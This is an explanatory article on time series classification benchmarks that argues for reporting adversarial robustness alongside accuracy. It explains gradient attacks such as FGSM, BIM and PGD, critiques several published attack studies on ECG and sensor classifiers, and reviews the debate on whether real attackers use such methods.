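# Reporting adversarial robustness alongside accuracy in time series and other classification benchmarks

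## What do classification benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

A classification benchmark is a public collection of labelled data that researchers use to compare classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. The usual score is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. It does not measure how the classifier handles inputs that someone has altered on purpose. For many classifiers, a person who can study the program can find a very small change to an input that makes the classifier assign it a different label. Some researchers have therefore proposed that benchmarks also report adversarial robustness, which is resistance to such changes.

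Time series classification is one of the fields in which researchers have proposed reporting adversarial robustness alongside accuracy. A time series is an ordered sequence of measurements, and the classifier gives the whole sequence one label. The dataset ECG200 holds 200 electrocardiogram traces, each covering a single heartbeat in 96 measurements. Of these, 133 are labeled normal and 67 myocardial infarction, or heart attack (RDocumentation, *ecg200*). Half the traces are used for training and half for testing (dataset listing in *TimePoint*, 2025). A simple method gives each test trace the label of the training trace closest to it, point by point. Its error rate on ECG200 is 0.120 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, *The UCR Time Series Archive*, 2018), so it labels 88 of the 100 test traces correctly. The error rate does not show how close those 88 came to being mislabeled.

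*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traced the data to their origin and found that all 200 beats came from one recording of one patient. Even the 88% therefore describes only other beats from the recording that supplied the training data, and is no evidence about a second patient.

### The UCR and UEA archives

ECG200 belongs to the UCR archive (University of California, Riverside), the standard collection of single-channel datasets. Its founders opened it in 2002 with sixteen datasets. According to Dau and colleagues, most earlier papers in the field tested a new method on one artificial dataset of the authors' own making, which made comparison nearly impossible. The archive grew to 85 datasets in 2015 and 128 in 2018. They include heartbeats, gestures and household power use, but also food spectra and the outlines of leaves or bones, converted to one-dimensional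 series. The UEA archive (University of East Anglia), its companion for recordings with several channels, started with 30 datasets, described in *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018). *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, 2026) presents an expansion of the UEA archive to 133 problems under the new name Multiverse.

Every UCR dataset comes with a fixed split into training and test series. The proportions vary widely. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) reports that 81.8% of the series in FordB, an engine-noise dataset, are in the training set, while 99.0% of those in FreezerSmallTrain are in the test set. The split was fixed so that results could be reproduced exactly. Anyone who reruns a deterministic method should get the same number to the last digit, and a different number points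 to a bug.

The drawback is that scores on small test sets are unstable. Dau and colleagues describe a researcher whose results for one such method differed from theirs by as much as 6% on some datasets because one side had stored the data to six decimal places and the other to eight. Often, the predicted label had changed for only a single test series. Some archive series evidently lie so close to a class boundary that a difference in the seventh decimal place can change their predicted label, even without an adversarial attack.

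The curators also z-normalised most of the series. They subtracted the series mean from each value and divided the result by the series standard deviation, so that each normalised series has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Dau and colleagues defend this with GunPoint, a dataset in which actors either draw a gun or point a finger on camera. The absolute height of the hand would help a classifier a little, but a classifier that relied on it would fail if the camera later zoomed in or an actor wore higher heels. Normalisation thus protects against changes in offset and scale before any testing starts.

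Not every dataset in the archive is normalised. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) reports that the first 85 datasets came normalised but some of the 43 added later did not, and that only two of the 112 datasets it used were not normalised. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026), which used a different selection, reports nine out of 85. Anyone who changes these series by a fixed amount has to check whether they are normalised, because 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in a normalised series but could be a much larger or smaller fraction in a raw one.

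### How researchers rank classifiers

For current practice the best guide is a large comparison on the archive. Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023), in *Bake off redux*, ran about forty classifiers on the 112 datasets with series of equal length. Four families matter for the robustness literature:

- **1-NN DTW** (nearest neighbour with dynamic time warping) gives a test series the label of the closest training series, after stretching and compressing the time axis to line the two up.
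- **Convolutional networks** slide learned filters along the series and pass the results through further layers; ResNet is a deeper version with shortcut connections between layers.
- **ROCKET** applies thousands of random filters, keeps two summary numbers from each, and fits a linear classifier to those numbers.
- **HIVE-COTE** takes a weighted vote among several quite different classifiers, one of them an ensemble of ROCKET models in its second version (HC2).

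The comparison reports five scores for prediction, here averaged over the 112 datasets:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Log loss | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN DTW | 0.756 | 0.739 | 0.820 | 8.812 | 0.752 |
| CNN | 0.727 | 0.704 | 0.857 | 2.129 | 0.717 |
| ResNet | 0.833 | 0.818 | 0.940 | 1.112 | 0.827 |
| ROCKET | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.903 | 4.748 | 0.864 |
| HC2 | 0.891 | 0.871 | 0.968 | 0.365 | 0.886 |

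Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy of each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. Log loss penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found.

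Middlehurst and colleagues trained and tested each method 30 times per dataset, once on the archive's own split and then on reshuffled splits with the same class proportions. They ranked the methods by accuracy on each dataset, with 1 as the best rank, and ordered them by average rank over all datasets. They then used pairwise Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, corrected for the number of tests, to group methods that did not differ significantly in accuracy. HC2 ranked first. It was more accurate than the runner-up, a ROCKET descendant called MultiROCKET-Hydra, on 59 datasets, less accurate on 46 and tied on 7, with a mean lead of 0.7 percentage points. That lead disappeared on 30 newly gathered datasets, where the two shared the top group with three other methods. Middlehurst and colleagues acknowledge that years of development against the same archive may have biased the design of HIVE-COTE.

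All five scores are computed on unaltered test series, and the sixth quantity in the comparison is training time, so none of them measures robustness. Log loss takes confidence into account, but it can't replace a robustness measure because a classifier can be confident and correct about one series and wrong about another that differs only slightly.

The choice of datasets can mislead as badly as the choice of score. Dau and colleagues showed this with a deliberately poor method that discards the first quarter of every series and then applies the standard nearest-neighbour rule. On 20 datasets selected to favour it, the method beat the same rule on the full series every time. On all 85 datasets then in the archive, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. Results from robustness studies that cover only a handful of datasets may be skewed in the same way, unless the researchers explain how they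 chose the datasets.

### What the datasets test

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, scrambled the time steps to test whether a high rank on the archive reflects skill with sequences. In each run, they applied the same random reordering to all training and test series, so each time step moved to the same new position in every series but had different neighbours. They retrained two classifiers that depend on neighbouring values. MiniRocket, a faster version of ROCKET, did about as well as before on 38 of 112 datasets (34%), and Catch-22, which computes 22 summary features, did so on 36 (32%). "About as well" means that accuracy fell, if at all, by no more than the summed standard deviations of the two sets of five runs. Doubling this tolerance raised the share to about half. The rule is lenient towards datasets whose scores vary a lot between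 runs, so the first figures are safer to rely on.

Zhang and colleagues trace the result mainly to alignment. In a food spectrum, position 50 is the same wavelength in every sample, so the data are in effect a table with one column per position. Swelam and colleagues also object to many of the labels. In their audit, 52 of the 128 UCR datasets pose no real prediction problem. In three of these, the task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced a recording that was made to detect bleeding. In 41 datasets the test set is not independent of the training set, and for another 65 the documentation is too sparse to tell. Language-model agents drafted and cross-checked the audit, and the authors decided disputed cases, so individual verdicts may change. A robustness score computed on these datasets has the same weaknesses.

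### Deliberate changes, faults and new sources

In ordinary speech, "robustness" covers several ways that inputs can differ from the test set. Suppose a hospital installs a heartbeat classifier. A loose electrode may add noise or drop some of the values, and corruption robustness is the ability to stay accurate under such accidental faults. The hospital may also start to record new patients or buy a different machine, which changes the source of the data even though each trace is clean. Adversarial robustness is the ability to stay accurate when someone searches for the small change to a given trace that is most likely to make the classifier mislabel it.

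The archive contains a little material on the second of these problems. In GesturePebbleZ1, the same four people appear in the training and test data, while in GesturePebbleZ2, as Swelam and colleagues note, two people supply the training data and the other two supply the test data. FordB's test data were collected under noisier operating conditions than its training data. The archive has nothing comparable for deliberate changes, and a fixed file could hardly provide it, because the worst change to a series depends on the classifier.

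An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the classifier gives a wrong or different label. "Slightly" needs a number. Write the series as x = (x₁, …, xₘ) and the change as δ = (δ₁, …, δₘ). A norm measures the size of δ, and two norms dominate the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change at any one point

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₘ²), the square root of the summed squared changes

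The perturbation budget ε is the largest size an evaluation allows for a perturbation δ, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The measured size depends on the norm. A change of 0.1 at all 96 points of an ECG200 trace has size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.98 in the ℓ2 norm.

A robustness figure has no definite meaning without a threat model, which specifies the allowed changes, including their norm and budget, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's internals, such as its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker either has access only to the model's outputs or attacks a substitute model and hopes that the result carries over.

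### Three gradient attacks

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss L(x, y), which is small when the network assigns the series x its correct label y with high confidence. The best-known white-box attacks keep the weights fixed and adjust x to increase the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each point of the series, how fast the loss rises as the value at that point increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size:

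x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Each point moves up or down by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁰ = x,  xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Here "clip" moves any point that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random place within the budget and repeats the same update. It often does this from several starting places and keeps the most damaging result. PGD also works with the ℓ2 norm. Each step then follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the attack scales any total change longer than ε back to length ε.

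A series of three points is enough to show the difference. Let a classifier compute the score

s = 2x₁ + 20(x₂ − 0.4)² + 0.5x₃ − 0.5

and answer "normal" if s is positive and "abnormal" otherwise. The series (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) is normal, and its score is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. For a normal series the loss rises as s falls, so the attacker wants to lower s. The slopes of s at the three points are 2, 40(0.3 − 0.4) = −4 and 0.5. The first and third points must therefore go down and the second up. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2 and BIM steps of α = 0.1, the attacks run as follows:

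| Stage | Series | Score s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) | 0.6 | normal |
| FGSM | (0.3, 0.5, −0.4) | 0.1 | normal |
| BIM, step 1 | (0.4, 0.4, −0.3) | 0.15 | normal |
| BIM, step 2 | (0.3, 0.4, −0.4) | −0.1 | abnormal |

FGSM fails because it moves the middle point past 0.4, where that point's contribution is smallest, and the contribution rises again. BIM reaches 0.4 after one step. The slope there is zero, so the middle point stays put while the other two keep moving. The final change is (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2), which measures 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.3 in the ℓ2 norm. An evaluator who had run only FGSM would have wrongly recorded this series as robust at ε = 0.2. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still labelled correctly under the strongest allowed change that was found, can be too high for this reason.

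All three attacks need a useful gradient, and of the four families only the convolutional networks provide one directly. ROCKET summarizes each filter's output with two numbers. One of them, the share of positive values, changes in jumps and has zero slope nearly everywhere, and MiniRocket keeps only that number. HIVE-COTE's votes come partly from decision trees, whose outputs also change in jumps, and standard 1-NN DTW has no training loss for an attack to increase. An evaluator needs black-box attacks or a smooth approximation to test these methods, and a gradient attack's failure against them is weak evidence that they are robust.

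## Who first proposed robustness as a score for time series classifiers, and on what evidence?

The first known attack on a nearest-neighbour time series classifier used a smooth approximation of this kind. In *Adversarial sample crafting for time series classification with elastic similarity measures*, Oregi, Del Ser and colleagues (2018) softened the nearest-neighbour rule and combined it with dynamic time warping. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* that adversarial examples fooled the softened classifier on synthetic_control, a dataset of computer-generated series. They knew of no other attack on general time series classifiers, but noted that Oregi and colleagues had used only one simulated dataset and a type of classifier that other methods had since surpassed in accuracy.

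### Gradient attacks on 85 datasets

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues chose ResNet, then among the most accurate classifiers on the archive, and trained it on each of the 85 datasets in the 2015 edition. They then ran FGSM and BIM on the test series with ε = 0.1, a value they set "heuristically" following earlier work on images. FGSM lowered mean accuracy by 43.2 percentage points and BIM by 56.89. The full table in Ismail Fawaz's code repository (2019) gives mean accuracies of 83.2% before any attack, 40.0% after FGSM and 27.3% after BIM, which makes the BIM reduction 55.9 points, about one less than the paper states.

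The average hides a wide spread, as a few of the datasets show:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | After FGSM (%) | After BIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoLeadECG | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| yoga | 87.2 | 45.4 | 12.8 |
| FordA | 91.8 | 33.9 | 21.6 |
| Coffee | 100.0 | 50.0 | 35.7 |
| synthetic_control | 100.0 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 95.9 | 92.5 | 91.6 |
| Two_Patterns | 100.0 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
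| DiatomSizeReduction | 30.1 | 46.7 | 34.6 |

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues illustrate a motive for such an attack with the Coffee dataset, which contains spectra of Arabica and Robusta beans. A seller could pass off the cheaper Robusta as Arabica. They suggest that attackers might similarly want to hide an engine fault or disguise which appliances a household runs. These attacks all require altering the recorded measurements before they reach the classifier. The researchers assume this access in their experiments and do not test whether a real attacker could get it.

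On FordA, BIM brings ResNet's accuracy close to zero as the attack budget ε grows. FGSM becomes ineffective at large ε, probably because it overshoots, as in the three-point example above.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues offer two explanations for why some datasets were hard to attack. First, three of the six hardest (CBF, Two_Patterns and synthetic_control) are simulated, and small changes may not be enough to blur classes designed to look distinct. Second, a fixed limit per point allows less total change in a shorter series, and ItalyPowerDemand has the shortest series in the archive, with 24 points each. Both attacks needed ε of at least 0.3 on the ItalyPowerDemand series that the researchers show as an example.

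Neither explanation accounts for much. MALLAT is also simulated, but BIM cut accuracy on it from 96.6% to 4.6%. TwoLeadECG has only 82 points per series, but the classifier still lost nearly all its accuracy on it. The resistance of synthetic_control also complicates the earlier work, because Oregi and colleagues had shown their attack only on that dataset. The two results don't contradict each other, though, since the classifiers and attacks differ.

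Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran the attacks without using the true test labels, so each attack presumably pushed a series away from the label ResNet had predicted, which could correct a wrong prediction. On yoga, which has two classes, accuracy after BIM was 12.8%, exactly ResNet's original error rate. The same match occurs on six other two-class datasets (BeetleFly, Ham, Herring, MiddlePhalanxOutlineCorrect, Strawberry and Wine). BIM probably reversed every prediction on these datasets, including the wrong ones. Robust accuracy on yoga would then be 0%, because no series was classified correctly both before and after the attack. Corrected predictions probably also explain the rise in accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction, where about 70% of ResNet's original predictions were wrong. The average reductions in accuracy therefore understate how vulnerable ResNet was at this budget.

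The researchers then tested a second network, the fully convolutional network (FCN), on the series they had altered to fool ResNet. FCN has three convolutional layers and no shortcut connections. Its mean accuracy fell by 38.2 points on the FGSM series and 42.8 on the BIM series, although the attacks had not used its weights. The researchers published the altered series and suggested that others test their own classifiers on them as a first step towards finding vulnerable models.

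Using such a file as a benchmark would give new classifiers an advantage over ResNet. On the Wafer dataset, the BIM series cut ResNet's accuracy from 99.8% to 7.3% but FCN's only from 99.7% to 81.2%. The gap arises because the attack was aimed at ResNet, and FCN might do as badly under an attack aimed at it.

### A recommendation to score robustness

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did not go as far as asking for a second score, but in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) recommended that developers of time series classifiers "consider model robustness as an evaluative metric" and add adversarial examples to their training data. A journal version with the same title appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

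Karim and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on 1-NN DTW as well as on neural networks. Because 1-NN DTW has no gradient, they trained a small neural network (the student) to imitate it and attacked the student. They then checked whether the altered series also fooled the original classifier (the teacher). Like the FCN test, this method depends on attacks transferring from one model to another.

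The first step is to collect the teacher's answers. The teacher has learned from the archive's training set, which the attacker never sees. Karim and colleagues divided the archive's test set into two halves with the same class proportions, gave the first half to the attacker and kept the second for a later check. The teacher labels each series in the first half, and the student, a small convolutional network based on the LeNet-5 design, learns to reproduce the teacher's output. Its training loss is

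L = γ · (mismatch with the teacher) + (1 − γ) · (mismatch with the true label)

The student learns only from the teacher's predicted labels in the black-box attack (γ = 1), and also from the teacher's score for each class in the white-box attack (γ = 0.5).

An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier reports no such preferences, so Karim and colleagues constructed them. For each class c, they take the distance d_c from the test series to the nearest training series of that class and compute

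p_c = exp(−d_c) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ)

The nearest class gets the largest value, so the label stays the same. For example, distances of 1 and 2 to two classes give values of 0.73 and 0.27.

The second step trains another network, the generator, to alter series so that the student mislabels them. The generator receives a series x together with the gradient of the student's probability for a chosen target class t. It returns an altered series x̂. With s(x) for the student's class probabilities, its loss is

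L = β · ‖x̂ − x‖² + ‖s(x̂) − r(s(x), t)‖²

The first term penalises large changes. The second pulls the student's output towards r, a version of its original output in which the target class has the highest probability. To construct r, the method sets the target's probability to 1.5 times the largest one and rescales the result to sum to 1. If the student gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the target is the second, r is about 0.38, 0.57 and 0.05. The target class leads only narrowly and the other two keep their original order, so reaching r should need less distortion than making the student completely certain of the target.

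After training, the generator alters a new series in a single pass. Karim and colleagues point out that a small portable device could therefore run the attack.

They ran four attacks, which differ in what the generator trains against:

| Attack | Generator trains against | Information about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, 1-NN DTW | Student | Labels only |
| White-box, 1-NN DTW | Student | Class preferences computed from distances |
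| Black-box, FCN | Student | Labels only |
| White-box, FCN | The FCN itself | Full access, including gradients |

The white-box attack on 1-NN DTW is much weaker than the name suggests, because it still relies on a model that imitates the classifier, while the white-box attack on FCN uses the actual network.

### What the counts showed

Karim and colleagues used 42 datasets of sensor, heart, eye-movement or blood-flow recordings from the October 2018 edition, because they saw a possible security concern in these areas. Three of the datasets are the pig-identification ones that Swelam and colleagues later criticised. The main score was the number of adversarial examples. A series counted only if the classifier labelled it correctly before the attack and differently afterwards, so the score avoids the problem with wrong predictions that become right.

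They compared the attacks using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests on the counts from the 42 datasets. The white-box attack on FCN found significantly more adversarial examples than each of the others. It found more than the white-box attack on 1-NN DTW on 36 datasets and fewer on 6 (p = 6.7 × 10⁻⁷). The two attacks on 1-NN DTW did not differ significantly (p = 0.19), which is unsurprising because both go through a student model.

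The preprint contradicts itself about the black-box attack on FCN. One passage in the results says this attack found more adversarial examples than either attack on 1-NN DTW, and cites the Wilcoxon test as confirmation. A later passage says that FCN had the fewest adversarial examples after black-box attacks. The dataset tables support the later passage. The black-box attack found fewer adversarial examples for FCN than for 1-NN DTW on 32 datasets, more on 7 and the same number on 3. The p-value of 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ shows that the counts differ systematically, but not which classifier had fewer.

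The preprint concludes that FCN is prone to more attacks than 1-NN DTW. That holds only for the white-box comparison, in which the attacker could use FCN's gradients but had to imitate 1-NN DTW with a student model. When the attacker saw only labels and had to use a student for both classifiers, 1-NN DTW was prone to more attacks. This doesn't establish that FCN is more robust, because the student may have imitated one classifier better than the other.

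Karim and colleagues also ran the generators on the second half of each test set without retraining them. FCN again had the most adversarial examples under the white-box attack and the fewest under the black-box attack. The generators had thus learned changes that also work on new series.

### Why a count makes a poor score

Karim and colleagues suggest that researchers use the number of adversarial examples to measure a model's robustness. The number depends heavily on the size of the test set, however. Dividing it by the number of series attacked, half of the 2018 test set, gives a very different picture:

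| Dataset | Series attacked | Black-box, 1-NN DTW | White-box, 1-NN DTW | Black-box, FCN | White-box, FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | 9 (30%) | 9 (30%) | 3 (10%) | 22 (73%) |
| ECG200 | 50 | 8 (16%) | 8 (16%) | 4 (8%) | 25 (50%) |
| Wafer | 3,082 | 1,843 (60%) | 1,295 (42%) | 543 (18%) | 2,805 (91%) |
| StarLightCurves | 4,118 | 752 (18%) | 591 (14%) | 577 (14%) | 899 (22%) |

FCN looks about 40 times as vulnerable on StarLightCurves as on Car by the count (899 against 22), but it is less than a third as vulnerable by the rate.

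The conversion also shows that some counts don't fit the 2018 archive, which Karim and colleagues cite. For FordB, the white-box attack on FCN reportedly found 868 adversarial examples, but the whole 2018 test set has only 810 series. The 2015 edition had the training and test sets swapped, with 3,636 test series. Half of those would be 1,818, which makes the rate a plausible 48%. FordA and Earthquakes also have counts larger than half their 2018 test sets, and their training and test sets were swapped in the 2015 edition too. The counts for the other 39 datasets all fit. Karim and colleagues therefore probably used the 2015 split for FordA, FordB and Earthquakes.

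Even with the right test-set size, these rates differ from the usual attack success rate, which divides by the number of series the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The difference matters when comparing classifiers with different clean accuracy. A classifier that mislabels every series gets a count of zero, the best possible score, because it has no correct labels for an attack to change. On Phoneme, ResNet's clean accuracy was only 33.3%, so an attack could have changed at most a third of the test series from right to wrong.

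The choice of target class can matter even more. Karim and colleagues set it to class 1 in all their main experiments. On Trace, three of the four attacks then found no adversarial examples, and the white-box attack on FCN found one. With class 2 as the target, the numbers became:

- 9 for the black-box attack on 1-NN DTW
- 3 for the white-box attack on 1-NN DTW
- 1 for the black-box attack on FCN
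- 37 for the white-box attack on FCN

Half of the Trace test set is 50 series, so the rate for the last attack rose from 2% to 74% with no change to the classifier. Karim and colleagues report this and explain that an attack succeeds more easily between similar classes. Training toward a fixed target also does little to make the generator change the label of a series that already belongs to the target class. To measure the worst case, an evaluator would have to try every other class as the target for each series and count a success if any of them worked.

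The method also has no perturbation budget to limit the size of the changes, only the weight β, for which Karim and colleagues tried five values between 0.1 and 0.00001. They report the mean squared error between the original and altered series separately. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used would keep this error at or below 0.01, but the black-box attacks on FCN all have average errors of at least 0.026. The white-box attack on FCN with Wafer has an error of 0.420, or a typical change of about 0.65 at each point, which is 0.65 standard deviations if the series is normalised.

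Karim and colleagues' tests support the claim that the black-box attacks on FCN made smaller changes than those on 1-NN DTW (p = 0.018 and 0.003), but not their description of the FCN changes as indiscernible. On ECG200 the mean squared error was 0.138, a typical change of 0.37 at each point. A cardiologist might well notice a change of that size, and the study did not ask anyone to judge. The 91% on Wafer is therefore evidence that large changes can fool FCN, and it is not directly comparable with the ResNet results because the attacks used different perturbation budgets.

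### Series with several channels

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020), Harford and colleagues extended the student-and-generator attack to recordings with several channels. They tested it on 18 datasets and again recommended robustness as an evaluation metric. The paper also repeats the contradictory sentences about black-box attacks on FCN.

This time the paper lists test-set sizes, so a reader can calculate rates without looking up the archive edition. One count for ArticularyWordRecognition is 223 of 300 test series (74%), and one for JapaneseVowels is 224 of 370 (61%). These rates are correct if the counts cover the whole test set. However, the paper describes the same division into halves as the earlier work, and both counts are too large to come from only half the test set.

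In *Generating Adversarial Samples on Multivariate Time Series using Variational Autoencoders*, Harford, Karim and Darabi (2021) then replaced the generator with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each series into a short code with some randomness and rebuilds a series from it. They tested it on 30 datasets, again against 1-NN DTW and FCN, and found that it raised the fraction of successful adversarial examples. Reporting a fraction corrects for the size of the test set, but researchers must still choose which target class to use and how large a change to allow.

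They also report that a simple defence made the classifiers less vulnerable while preserving accuracy. In the later paper *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues still describe the existing attacks for time series as few, and mostly adaptations rather than new designs.

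## Why report robustness next to accuracy?

Security is the most familiar reason for reporting robustness, and Karim and colleagues chose the datasets for their attacks with it in mind. Four other arguments, which don't assume that somebody wants a wrong label, concern safety in rare conditions, choosing between equally accurate models, developers' incentives, and diagnosing what a model has learned.

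### Someone may gain from a wrong label

The security argument depends on three premises: that someone profits from an error, that this person can alter the measurements before the classifier receives them, and that a small computed change is a practical way to cause the error. The first is easy to accept. A household that tampers with its electricity meter pays less if the utility's detector labels its consumption curve as normal. In the example from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, the coffee seller earns more if Robusta is classified as Arabica. A clinic could bill an insurer for treatment if a program found a heart-rhythm disorder in a healthy patient.

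The best-known medical case is *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020), published in *Nature Medicine*. The details here are from the preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019). Han and colleagues used 8,528 single-lead recordings from a public competition, each 9 to about 60 seconds long. They fall into four classes: 5,076 normal, 758 with atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), 2,415 with another rhythm and 279 that are mostly noise. Han and colleagues trained a 13-layer convolutional network, which they say won the competition, on 90% of the recordings, and its clean accuracy on the rest was 0.88.

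Ordinary PGD left square-edged steps in the traces that no heart would produce. Han and colleagues therefore optimised a raw change θ and added only a smoothed version of it to the recording x:

x′ = x + (1/m) Σᵢ (θ ⊛ Kᵢ)

The operation ⊛ replaces each value of θ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights Kᵢ that follow a bell curve. The attack averages over m = 5 such curves, which span 5 to 19 points. It starts from the result of 20 ordinary PGD steps and then runs 40 more on θ, keeping every value of θ between −10 and 10 on the scale of the recordings. The smoothed change stays within the same limit because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it.

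The attack changed the label of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, only a change to "normal" counted as a success, because that is the error that could leave a patient untreated. Given the clean accuracy of 88%, the success rate implies a robust accuracy of roughly 0.88 × 0.26, or 23%.

Two clinicians then compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. In a separate test, they correctly picked out the altered recording in 95% of 100 pairs made with ordinary PGD and 62% of 100 pairs made with the smooth attack. Guessing would give 50%, so the preprint's word for the smooth examples, "indistinguishable", is a little too strong. More importantly, the diagnosis hardly ever changed for a human reader. In *ECGadv* (2019), a separate study of attacks on electrocardiogram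 classifiers, cardiologists labeled 48 shuffled recordings and gave every altered one the same label as its original.

It is less clear whether anyone could mount such an attack. The attacker would need access to the network's internals and the ability to alter the digital recording. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports that the researchers themselves thought a hacker would find the attack difficult to reproduce on a device such as a smartphone. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) criticises earlier attacks as software simulations with little discussion of feasibility, and designs its perturbations around physical constraints.

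A dishonest clinic already has access to the file. Han and colleagues list altered insurance claims among the possible motives, along with biased clinical trials and attacks on pacemakers. But a clinic that can edit the file can also replace it with another patient's recording, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Han and colleagues propose certifying that nobody has altered the data since the device captured it, which would block both the edit and the replacement.

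### Would an attacker choose a small change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, based their criticism on this kind of alternative. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test input and may change it only within a small norm. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

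Researchers often motivate robustness by imagining an attacker who alters a stop sign so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over, which needs no expertise and works in any light. Real attackers face other constraints. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must evade a copyright filter while keeping the fight watchable, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch.

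Much the same holds for time series. The electricity thief needs a low bill and a usage curve that looks like a household's, but has no reason to stay within 0.1 standard deviations of the true curve at every point. The coffee seller could submit real Arabica for testing and then ship Robusta.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for an error. This would work about 12% of the time against Han and colleagues' network. A defence that raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy makes this attack succeed more often.

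Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this reasoning in the paper itself. In his view, the error rate on a random test set is the wrong measure for security, because an attacker looks for errors that are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. FGSM reliably produces such errors, although the inputs it finds are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible inputs.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) later looked for evidence of what attackers do in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. They then examined the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages that imitated the most frequently targeted sites.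 Two of the researchers inspected about half of these and stopped when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23), cropping it (20) or leaving the name out (16).

This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain, while a gradient attack can produce a wrong label with high confidence. In both examples illustrated by Han and colleagues, the network assigned 100% confidence to the wrong label. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they could not rule out gradient methods even for the pages they inspected. When they ask in their 2023 conference slides whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

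They also object that researchers attack a single model, while a criminal has to defeat a whole system. Facebook's spam defence has four layers. The first three look for automation, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual patterns of activity, and the fourth contains the classifiers that researchers usually study. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer blocked them. A robustness score for the classifier alone would be a poor measure of how hard such a system is to beat.

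The criticism still applies. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detection, where outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor send it test queries. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks in that field have large drawbacks and little benefit.

These objections limit the security argument to cases where an attacker can alter a recording but not replace it, and must get it past a person who would notice a large change. A clinic might meet these conditions if a cardiologist compares its files with the patient's earlier recordings. Most datasets in the UCR archive have no such attack scenario. For example, some contain leaf outlines, which nobody would gain from mislabelling.

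### Arguments that need no attacker

A classifier in use will meet faults that its test set did not contain, and some may resemble the worst case. If every fault stays within the perturbation budget, accuracy on the affected inputs cannot fall below the true robust accuracy. High robust accuracy would therefore be reassuring even if nobody attacked the classifier.

Random errors almost never produce the worst case. Take a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the points, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift s by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. Random errors of +ε or −ε at each point typically shift it by only ε · √(Σwᵢ²), because most of them cancel. With equal weights on the 96 points of an ECG200 trace, the attacker's shift is about 9.8 times (√96) the typical random shift. The probability that all 96 random signs match the attacker's choice is 2⁻⁹⁶, about 1 in 8 × 10²⁸.

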